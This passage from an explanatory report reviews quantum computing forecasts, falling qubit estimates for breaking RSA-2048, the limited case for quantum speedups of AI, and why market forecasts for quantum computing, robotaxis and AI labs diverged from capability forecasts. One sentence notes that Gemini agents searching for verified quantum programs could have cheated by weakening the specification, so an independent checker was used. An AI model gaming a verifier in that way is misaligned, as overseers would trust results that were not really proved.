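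## How accurate have quantum computing forecasts been, and what would quantum computers add to AI?

Quantum computing companies have met many of their targets for the size of their machines, but the useful results they promised have come late or not at all. Researchers have also found ways to do the same calculation on a much smaller machine, which early forecasts did not allow for. AI is speeding up quantum research, but so far there is little evidence that quantum computers would speed up AI.

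### Physical and logical qubits

A conventional computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in *qubits*, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Engineers make qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light. Algorithms can use these combinations to solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps than any known conventional method, but they offer no gain on most problems.

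Errors are the main obstacle for quantum computers. Sevilla and Riedel noted in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) that the best experiments could run about 1,000 operations before an error became likely. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues write in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) that many of the most promising applications need between a billion and a million billion operations.

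A *logical qubit* is an error-corrected unit of quantum information built from many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits in a way that reveals errors but not the stored information. A program called a *decoder* then works out which errors have probably occurred, so the machine can allow for them. In the most studied scheme, the *surface code*, this works only if fewer than about 1% of physical operations go wrong. Adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable when the error rate is below that threshold and less reliable when it is above.

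Sevilla and Riedel turned this relationship into an index, the number of "generalized logical qubits" a machine could support:

N_L = N_P ÷ [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) ÷ log(p_th / p) + 1]²

Here N_P is the number of physical qubits, p is their error rate, p_th is the 1% threshold and p_L is the error rate the calculation can tolerate. The table applies the formula with p_L set to one error in a trillion operations.

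| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits from 100,000 physical ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 18,600 | 5 |
| 0.1% | about 1,500 | 66 |
| 0.01% | about 320 | 309 |

If a company doubled its machine from 100,000 to 200,000 physical qubits while the error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, it could announce a record qubit count, but the machine would support about a sixth as many logical qubits as before.

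### Roadmaps and what the companies delivered

IBM, Google and IonQ have all published dated targets, some for the number of qubits and others for what their machines will be able to do.

| Forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023 | Hit all three |
| IBM, 2022 | More than 4,000 qubits in 2025 | Missed |
| Google, 2017 | A 49-qubit chip that beats any conventional computer at some task by the end of the year | About two years late, with 53 qubits |
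| Google, 2021 | A useful error-corrected computer by 2029 | Open |
| IonQ, 2020 | 64 "algorithmic qubits" in 2025 | Hit, under a definition IonQ changed in 2022 |
| IonQ, 2020 | "Broad quantum advantage" by 2025 | Missed |

IBM may have had good engineering reasons for missing its qubit target. After building the 1,121-qubit chip in 2023, it based its next systems on a 133-qubit chip that had lower error rates and could run longer programs. Customers would probably prefer the smaller chip, even though it would have looked like a severe setback to an investor who judged IBM by its qubit targets.

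Google's 2019 result was real but had no practical use. Google chose the task, sampling from the output of a random quantum circuit, because conventional computers are bad at it. Other researchers later found much faster ways to do the task on conventional computers.

IonQ's algorithmic qubits measure how large a program can be before errors spoil the result. This is more informative than a raw qubit count, but IonQ designed the measure and later revised it, so the company is judging its progress by its own standard. The promise of broad advantage is easier to judge. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (October 2026) described existing machines as having hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms expected to offer a practical advantage.

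Targets that are not yet due are steeper. Marin Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, lists several in *The Trouble with Quantum Computing and Q-Day Predictions* (2025), including about 200 logical qubits from IBM by 2029 and 2 million physical qubits from IonQ by 2030. IonQ had a machine with about 100 physical qubits in 2025, so meeting its target would require average growth of more than sevenfold a year. IBM's physical qubit count grew about threefold a year between 2021 and 2023, when the company was meeting its targets.

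### Two forecasts from outside the industry

The usual test for a large quantum computer is to factor a 2048-bit number, which has about 617 digits. RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system, is secure only because nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give such a number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that could do it. The task is a good criterion for settling forecasts because anyone can check the answer by multiplication.

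In *Quantum Computing* (2019), a committee of the US National Academies judged it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 encryption within the next decade. The committee declined to name a date because such a machine would need error rates 10 to 100 times lower and at least 100,000 times as many qubits, and it thought extrapolating that far was very uncertain.

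With about two years left, the forecast looks likely to come true, but it was a fairly easy one, and "highly unexpected" is not a probability. The committee also reported a base rate, which is more useful. Directors of other large engineering projects told it that a complex system takes at least 8 to 10 years to go from a finished design to a working demonstration. IBM published its design for the 200-qubit error-corrected machine in June 2025. At that rate, the machine would be demonstrated in 2033 to 2035 at the earliest, four to six years after IBM's date.

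The committee also warned that funding might decline if nobody found a commercial use for small, error-prone machines. It knew of no algorithm that could make effective use of them. No commercial use has clearly appeared since, yet investors have continued to put money in.

Sevilla and Riedel made the extrapolation that the committee had avoided. They collected the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines from papers and company announcements, then fitted a *log-linear regression*, which draws a straight line through the logarithms of the data and so assumes exponential progress. Machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, which suggests that engineers were trading off qubit count against error rate.

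The model gave two dates, both for the chance of faster progress than the trend:

- less than a 5% chance of proof-of-concept error-corrected computation on superconducting machines before 2026, which they defined as one generalized logical qubit
- less than a 5% chance of a machine able to break RSA-2048 before 2039, which they defined as 4,100 generalized logical qubits

Whether the first forecast held depends on which version a grader uses. In December 2024 Google reported that a logical qubit on its Willow chip had stored information for more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. Many physicists call that a proof of concept for error correction. But the chip did not compute with the stored information, and with 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, it scores about 0.02 on the index at the tolerance used above. Nobody reached the milestone early by the written definition.

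The second forecast now looks less accurate, although its deadline is far off. It assumed 4,100 logical qubits, which the best algorithms of the time required, but newer ones need about 1,400. If hardware capacity doubles at a steady rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by one and a half doubling periods without faster progress in hardware. Sevilla and Riedel warned that their figures were not all-things-considered probabilities. They thought their hardware assumptions were optimistic, but their model did not allow for better algorithms.

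### The shrinking machine

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney cut this estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), using the same hardware assumptions. Others have since published much lower figures with different assumptions.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
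|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Square grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million | The same |
| "Pinnacle" design, 2026 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | under 3 million | Each qubit linked to ten others |
| Atomic qubits, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | Atoms that the machine can rearrange |
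| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Almost no errors of one kind |

Gidney's machine is 20 times smaller but does a similar amount of work, as the qubit-days column (machine size multiplied by running time) shows. He reduced the number of qubits mainly by working with many small remainders instead of one huge number, packing idle logical qubits more densely, and using less space to prepare the special states that some operations consume. The calculation takes longer as a result. This is still a large gain for someone trying to build the machine, because running it for a week is far easier than adding 19 million qubits.

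The estimates below a million qubits depend on hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Pinnacle design needs connections that nobody has demonstrated on superconducting chips, and error-correcting codes that still lack efficient decoders. For a related problem, it describes a plain machine with half a million qubits as probably more feasible than an exotic one with fewer than 100,000.

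*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes the atomic design. The 10,000 figure is for breaking a different encryption system, which protects Bitcoin. The smallest versions for breaking RSA-2048 have 11,000 to 14,000 qubits but would take far longer than 97 days. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but have run error-corrected processing on at most about 500.

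*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest total, 22,593 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a French company that makes cat qubits. A *cat qubit* is a superconducting circuit that suppresses bit flips, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse, so error correction has to deal mainly with one other kind of error. The estimate assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anything yet measured. If each qubit had a bit flip about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

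Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that even Gidney's estimate assumes a perfect grid of qubits. Real chips have defective qubits, so a builder would have to make extra ones to work around them.

In 2019, a forecaster might have predicted when companies would reach 20 million qubits, but the estimated requirement has since fallen to one million, a difference of 4.3 doublings. If qubit counts double every two years, companies would reach the lower target almost nine years earlier. Babbush and colleagues warn that estimates cannot fall indefinitely, so it would be a mistake to assume another 20-fold cut by 2031, but assuming no further cut would repeat the error of the earlier models.

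### What experts and sceptics expect

Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has published an annual survey of quantum experts on how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number within 24 hours. In the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts gave an average chance of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

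These are ranges because respondents choose a band, such as 30–70%, and the average depends on whether an answer counts as the bottom or the top of its band. The higher ten-year average rose from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, then to 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025.

Ivezic, reviewing the latest survey in 2026, argues that the last jump could be noise, since the panel shrank from 37 people in 2023 to 26 in 2025 and a few changed minds could move the average. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Moving one of 26 people from the 5–30% band to the 30–70% band raises the higher average by 40 ÷ 26, or about 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. Changes in who answered could explain more of the rise. Ivezic also notes that the panel had no members based in China and that it answered before the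 lowest resource estimates came out. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani's company sells products that protect against quantum attacks.

It is too early to score the ten-year answers, but they are hard to reconcile with Sevilla and Riedel's estimate of 5% before 2039, a much lower probability for a later date. Most of the disagreement is about whether to extrapolate the hardware trend up to 2020 or to expect faster progress and better algorithms. Events since 2020 favour the experts on algorithms, but the evidence on hardware is still mixed.

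Some sceptics think a large quantum computer will never work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that engineers would have to control more continuously varying quantities than there are particles in the universe. Defenders reply that error correction does not require this, because measuring groups of qubits turns small drifts into a limited set of errors that the machine can identify. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued that noise will always stop error correction from reaching the quality it needs. Google's Willow result is evidence against Kalai's claim, since the logical error rate roughly halved each time Google enlarged the logical qubit. But the result involved only one logical qubit, and breaking RSA-2048 would take about 1,400 working together for hundreds of millions of steps.

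Other sceptics accept that quantum computers are physically possible but doubt the schedule. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports that Shor's algorithm, run on a public IBM machine, could factor only 15 and 21, which much smaller machines had factored years before. The researchers expect a million-qubit machine to need another 10 to 15 years of major advances. The factoring result looks worse than it is, because Shor's algorithm is of little use without error correction, and adding more qubits of the same quality does not help. The largest number factored will therefore stay almost flat until error correction works at scale and may then rise quickly, so its past trend is a poor basis for predicting either slow or fast progress.

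### Would quantum computers speed up AI?

Training an AI model consists largely of arithmetic on big tables of numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that, under certain conditions, solves a system of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. For a billion equations, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. Many proposals for quantum machine learning start from this algorithm or a similar one.

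The difficulty is getting the data in and out. The algorithm starts with the numbers already in a quantum state, but loading a billion ordinary numbers one at a time takes a billion steps, and the advantage disappears. The answer is also a quantum state, so a user can measure only a few summary facts about it before running everything again. Researchers have proposed a quantum memory that would load data quickly, but nobody has built one at a useful scale.

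In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any conventional one. It was one of the best-known examples of such a speedup. Their method assumed a data structure that lets the quantum computer load preferences quickly. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that a conventional computer with the same data structure can draw random samples from it, favouring the largest entries, and use them to make nearly as good a recommendation. The quantum algorithm might still be faster, but not exponentially so.

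Tang and others extended the approach to several more machine learning tasks. It works when a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, which is common but not universal. The first versions were also too slow to use. Tang's result therefore does not rule out a quantum advantage, but it shows that some of the promised speed-up came from the assumption about loading data rather than from quantum physics.

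A second approach avoids big data sets and trains a quantum circuit much as engineers train a neural network, by adjusting its settings a little at a time. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google found that in a large, randomly chosen circuit, almost every small adjustment has almost no effect on the result. They called this a *barren plateau*. The typical effect shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. If it falls as 2^(−n/2) for n qubits, detecting it takes about 2^n runs of the circuit. With 50 qubits and a million runs a second, detecting the effect of a single adjustment would take about 36 years.

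Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that these restrictions often make the circuit simple enough for a conventional computer to simulate. They did not prove this for every case, and choosing good starting parameters may also help.

The best practical test is *Better than classical?*, a 2024 study by Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum company Xanadu. They compared 12 popular quantum models with standard conventional ones on 160 data sets built from six kinds of classification task. The conventional models did better overall. When the researchers removed *entanglement*, the quantum link between qubits, from some of the quantum models, those models often performed as well or better. The tests used simulations of small circuits, so they cannot show how large ones would perform, but they do count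 against papers that reported an advantage at the same small scale. The result is more credible because it went against Xanadu's interest.

Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The proof establishes that a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer looks at its input than a classical computer only if the problem has some special structure. Factoring has such structure, a hidden repeating pattern, but nobody has shown that predicting text or recognising images does.

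On problems without special structure, quantum computers usually offer a *quadratic* speedup, so searching a million items takes about a thousand steps. This speedup is too small to compete with AI chips. Suppose a quantum computer performs 100,000 reliable steps a second and a conventional chip performs a million billion. The quantum computer then breaks even when a job takes each machine about 28 hours. Against 10,000 chips working in parallel, a modest number for an AI company, the break-even job takes about 32 years.

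The case for quantum machine learning is strongest when the data are themselves quantum. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed that, for some tasks, a quantum computer that stores and processes the states from a physics experiment can learn from exponentially fewer runs than a method that measures each state separately. They demonstrated the effect on up to 40 qubits. A quantum computer might also simulate molecules accurately enough to produce training data for AI models in chemistry. These uses would be valuable to science but would not make a general AI system cheaper to train.

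### What AI has done for quantum computing

The evidence that AI helps quantum computing is much stronger. One early use was in the decoder, which infers a quantum computer's likely errors from a stream of noisy measurements. In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaQubit, a neural network that made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate existing decoder on data from Google's Sycamore chip, and 30% fewer than a faster standard method. AlphaQubit showed that AI could make decoding more accurate, but it was still too slow to keep up with a superconducting quantum computer.

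In autumn 2026, several groups used language models to redesign quantum programs. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had a model propose circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked and scored them. For seven tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the best published designs. For the eighth, the search produced a new method for a step used in breaking encryption.

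Shirobokov and colleagues at Google tackled the harder problem of writing large quantum programs, which nobody can test without a large quantum computer. They wrote exact specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and teams of Gemini 4 agents searched for programs and proofs that they were correct. The agents could have cheated by weakening the specification, so an independent checker compared every submission with the original.

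| Task | Reduction in cost | Cost after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A common arithmetic function | more than 290-fold | 370,000 |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 11.8-fold | 459 trillion |
| Behaviour of a light-sensitive molecule | 8.2-fold | 606 trillion |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 2.5-fold | 437 billion |

The computing resources required are measured by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of *T gates*, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines. Most of the reduction in the fusion task came from representing the electrons on a grid of positions, which let the program use the physical rule that at most two electrons can occupy one point.

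These are large improvements over years of expert work, but the programs still need much better hardware. The fusion calculation now takes 4,338 logical qubits and about 106 billion T gates per run, down from about 960 billion, and a full study needs 500 runs. Early error-corrected machines will probably manage about a million operations. A single run therefore needs roughly 100,000 times more than that, down from roughly a million times. Closing the gap through software alone would take about five more improvements of the same size.

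Other papers report gains in related areas. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) reports cutting the resources needed to prepare simulations for real devices by up to 73%. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026) describes using an AI agent to design circuits that keep errors from spreading. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and Huang, 2026) describes a public contest in which people and AI agents more than halved the resource score of a Google circuit that is the main bottleneck in breaking Bitcoin's encryption.

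AI has also found new uses for quantum computers. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude discovered a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two methods that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. If a practical version follows, a large quantum computer would be more useful to an attacker than forecasters had assumed.

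All these results except the decoder reduce what a quantum computer has to do, but they don't help make qubits, wire them together or keep them cold. Anthropic suggests that its circuits could bring practical quantum computers sooner than expected. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on whether programs or hardware are the main obstacle. For the fusion calculation, hardware is still the main obstacle.

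### Does AGI depend on quantum hardware?

Nothing in the record suggests that AGI depends on quantum computing. The AI models behind the recent results in mathematics and programming run on conventional chips. None of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier mentions quantum computing. The main forecasts are based on trends in ordinary computing power, algorithms and research effort, so there would be no clear reason to change their dates if all quantum projects stopped.

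AI can reduce the need for a quantum computer. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. RSA-2048 remains far out of reach of this approach, so the quantum method keeps its advantage there. The advantage is less secure in chemistry and materials, where AI models on ordinary chips can often give a good enough approximation.

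In the invented claim that AGI, humanoid robots and quantum computing will merge by 2035, an assessor has good reason to raise the probability of quantum computing if AGI arrives first. In the earlier example, it rose from 0.2 on its own to 0.35 after AGI and robots had succeeded. There is no similar reason to think that a quantum computer would help bring about AGI. A company that treats quantum hardware as a step towards AGI therefore adds a condition that can fail and that doesn't make the rest of its forecast more likely.

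## Why do capability forecasts and market forecasts go wrong in different ways?

Most capability forecasts come true if one machine works. A forecast that a quantum computer will factor a 2048-bit number in 2034 is right if a single machine does it that year, whatever the machine costs and whether or not anyone buys a second one. A market forecast depends on the price and on thousands of separate decisions to buy, so it can fail even though the technology works. It can also succeed while the technology is behind schedule, because customers may be willing to buy a less capable product than the forecaster thought they needed.

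### The arithmetic of a market forecast

A typical market forecast multiplies three numbers:

total sales to date = possible buyers × share of them that have bought × price

Suppose 100,000 factories could use a planning system that costs $200,000 (all figures in this example are invented). If every factory bought one, sales would total $20 billion. This total is the number of factories times the share that buy times the price, so a forecaster who sets each of the three 30% too high gets a total about 2.2 times the correct one.

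The share that have bought is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it changes every year. It often follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then slow growth again as the remaining buyers run out. The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave the standard equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on 11 products, including refrigerators and black-and-white televisions:

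rate of adoption = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of possible buyers who have already bought. The number p measures how readily people buy without any example to follow, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share still left to persuade. For a product that starts with no buyers, the share after t years is:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

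The table applies this to the factory system with two sets of assumptions, either of which a company could defend before launch.

| Years after launch | Total sales if p = 0.005 and q = 0.4 | Total sales if p = 0.01 and q = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion | 3.3 |
| 10 | $8.2 billion | $17.6 billion | 2.1 |
| 15 | $16.9 billion | $19.9 billion | 1.2 |

Raising p by half a percentage point and q by 0.2 more than triples the five-year total but hardly changes the 15-year total. A forecaster can therefore be right about the eventual size of a market but badly wrong about the early years, which are the ones that matter to an investor.

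The curve also magnifies technical delays. If the system in the faster case launches two years late, sales by the original five-year date fall from $5.0 billion to $1.6 billion, two-thirds short of the target.

Results can differ from forecasts in four ways, and there are examples of each.

| | Sales or economic effect late, or small so far | Sales ahead of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability behind forecast** | Quantum computing | OpenAI in 2025, compared with the *AI 2027* scenario |
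| **Capability demonstrated or ahead of forecast** | Driverless cars; AI's effect on productivity | AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026, compared with most forecasts |

### Quantum computing: one estimate, five meanings

In 2019 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that quantum computing would be worth $2–5 billion to its users by 2024. In 2021 it raised the near-term figure to $5–10 billion and said this value could start to arrive between 2024 and 2026 if the hardware improved as quickly as its main suppliers had promised. Several of those suppliers were aiming to build a million-qubit machine as early as 2025, but none did.

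Bobier, Langione and colleagues revised the forecast for BCG in July 2024. They found that quantum computers still had no tangible advantage over conventional ones in business or science, and cut the near-term value to $100–500 million a year, from a range that had started at $5 billion.

BCG gave two reasons. First, quantum capability had fallen short, since error rates had stayed too high and researchers had found few new algorithms. Second, conventional computing, and AI in particular, had improved faster than BCG expected and could now handle some of the problems meant for quantum machines. A forecaster who looked only at quantum hardware would have missed the second reason. Cost was also an obstacle, as an hour on a quantum computer cost $1,000 to $5,000, compared with about five cents on a conventional one.

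BCG has published the same long-term estimate of $450–850 billion at least five times since 2019, but with different meanings and dates.

| Published | What the $450–850 billion measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Extra operating income for users | By 2050 |
| 2021 | Value shared between users (80%) and the quantum industry (20%) | In 15 to 30 years |
| 2023 | Net income for users | At maturity, around 2035 |
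| 2024 | Economic value, supporting an industry with sales of $90–170 billion | By 2040 |
| 2026 | "Value creation" | Long term |

The 2023 version comes from BCG (2023) and the 2026 version from *Quantum Is Getting Real. CEOs Need to Shape Where It Creates Value* (Langione, Park and colleagues, 2026), which also puts the "economic uplift" from mature quantum computing at up to $3.5 trillion. An estimate that stays the same while its date moves by 15 years and its definition changes is hard to treat as a measurement. BCG defended its forecast in 2024 by saying that the obstacles were all short-term. That may be right, but BCG had also said in 2021 that 90% of the value depended on better error correction, so most of the market forecast rested on a capability forecast.

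Sales of quantum computing have grown anyway. Langione and colleagues put the market at about $550 million in 2025, with companies spending more than universities and governments for the first time. Much of this money pays for experiments, so it is better evidence of interest than of usefulness. BCG had put revenue from commercial quantum research at over $300 million in 2020. If the two figures cover the same things, growth averaged no more than 13% a year. Reaching the $2.5–5 billion that Langione and colleagues forecast for 2030 would require average growth of 35% to 55% a year.

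The early 2030s could bring an extremely powerful machine with few practical uses. The hardware forecast would then be right and the market forecast wrong, as has already happened with driverless cars.

### Driverless cars: the first city and the next hundred

Around 2015 Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* pointed out that the definition was loose and included cars with features that let them accelerate, brake and steer. In June 2016 the research firm IHS Automotive raised its forecast for 2035 from about 12 million self-driving vehicles to almost 21 million. It expected annual sales to reach 600,000 by 2025, according to *Analysts Boost Forecast for Autonomous Vehicle Sales*. In 2025 the world's robotaxi companies were running only thousands of cars.

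According to Fortune (2016), IHS raised its forecast because of research by carmakers and technology companies, changes in regulation and a wave of investment. IHS also counted the 2020 Olympics as a factor. These factors showed that many companies were trying to build driverless cars, but gave little indication of whether the companies would succeed or how many people would buy the cars.

The carmakers missed their own dates too. Business Insider later reported that General Motors had planned a driverless taxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2019 and then postponed it indefinitely. BMW had promised a fully autonomous car for 2021 and replaced it with a driver-assistance system that needed a person ready to take over.

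Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came closest. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the capability arrived in one city in roughly the year many forecasters had named. But the market did not grow as forecast. Waymo (2018) had planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave the period as the first two years of production.

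Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day. That is about 7% of the number in the 2018 plan.

The plan called for a million trips a day from 20,000 cars. That is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, including charging, cleaning and the drive to the next passenger. Even a fleet of the planned size would probably have fallen short.

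A capability forecast can come true in the easiest place, but a market forecast comes true only if the technology also works in ordinary places. Safety does not explain most of the gap. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. In each new city, though, Waymo needs cars, depots, local testing and permission, and the permission can be withdrawn. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure. Meta's headsets likewise worked for years without anyone being able to show that a billion people wanted a metaverse.

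### AI laboratories: sales ahead of forecast

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated. The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 also predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. *Annualised revenue* is the current rate of sales extended over a year, for example the latest month's sales multiplied by 12.

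Epoch AI identified two reasons the forecast was too low. First, the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Second, the median forecast implied that sales would grow 3.4 times from the figure respondents saw, but they actually grew about 4.8 times. Each error lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4, and more recent sales data would have corrected the first.

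The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated sales and overestimated public concern about technology, which suggests that their errors did not come from a general enthusiasm for AI.

Later forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is the exception, and may prove too high.

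The AI 2027 scenario is an unusual case because it overestimated capability but underestimated sales. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that overall progress through 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, yet it puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Customers were evidently willing to pay for weaker systems than the scenario had assumed. Investors took longer than predicted to value OpenAI at $500 billion, a figure it reached in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

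Whether the revenue forecast was right depends on the measure. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was reportedly $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A prediction of "$18 billion in 2025" would be correct if it meant annualised revenue but clearly wrong if it meant revenue for the calendar year. The faster a company grows, the more these two figures differ.

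Anthropic's accounts show why the simple formula of buyers, share and price worked badly here. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 between September 2025 and September 2026. Existing customers also paid about nine times what they had paid a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A factory buys one planning system, but a company that pays for AI by use can increase its spending ninefold without signing a new contract, and can cut it just as easily.

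### Why the economy has hardly changed

AI has beaten most forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, but its effect on the whole economy is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that month that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the past year, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

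Todd notes that most forecasters had expected this small effect, so it was not a forecasting failure. Simple arithmetic also suggests the effect would be small. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. If those tasks took 5.7% of working time and AI saved a quarter of it (an invented figure), output per hour would rise by about 1.4%, spread over several years. Sales of $100 billion a year are only about a third of 1% of the US economy, and many of the customers are abroad.

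The economic historian Paul David described an earlier delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, when slightly more than half of that power was electric.

David argued that replacing the steam engine brought only a small gain by itself. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required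 newly designed factories, and few owners would scrap a profitable old one. Electricity also had to become cheaper first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change, so large economic effects will take decades. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also question the evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

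One reply is that software spreads faster than motors. ChatGPT spread within weeks because its users already owned the computers and phones it needed. The revenue figures support this reply, and Epoch AI takes them as a sign that AI is becoming useful faster than even people who expect AGI soon had predicted. Another reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. David's factory owners needed engineers to redesign their plants, and engineers were scarce. A capable enough AI could do much of the redesign itself, by rewriting a company's software, training its staff and reordering its tasks.

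The first reply is more convincing about use than about productivity. An office that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is like a factory that installed one electric motor but kept its old belts. The strength of the second reply depends on what causes the delay. AI could plausibly shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled work, but it can do much less about a cautious regulator, unsettled liability or a building with 20 years of use left. Waymo's experience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, while the spread of AI in programming fits their critics' account. Factories fall between these two cases, which is a reason to forecast their software and machinery separately.

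Expectations of a similar delay may be one reason why AI researchers dated full automation decades after HLMI.

### Revenue, profit and who keeps the money

A company can meet its revenue forecast and still lose money. Anthropic had to publish its accounts for its 2026 share sale, which made the difference between its revenue and its profit unusually easy to see.

| July to September 2026 | Amount |
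|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion |

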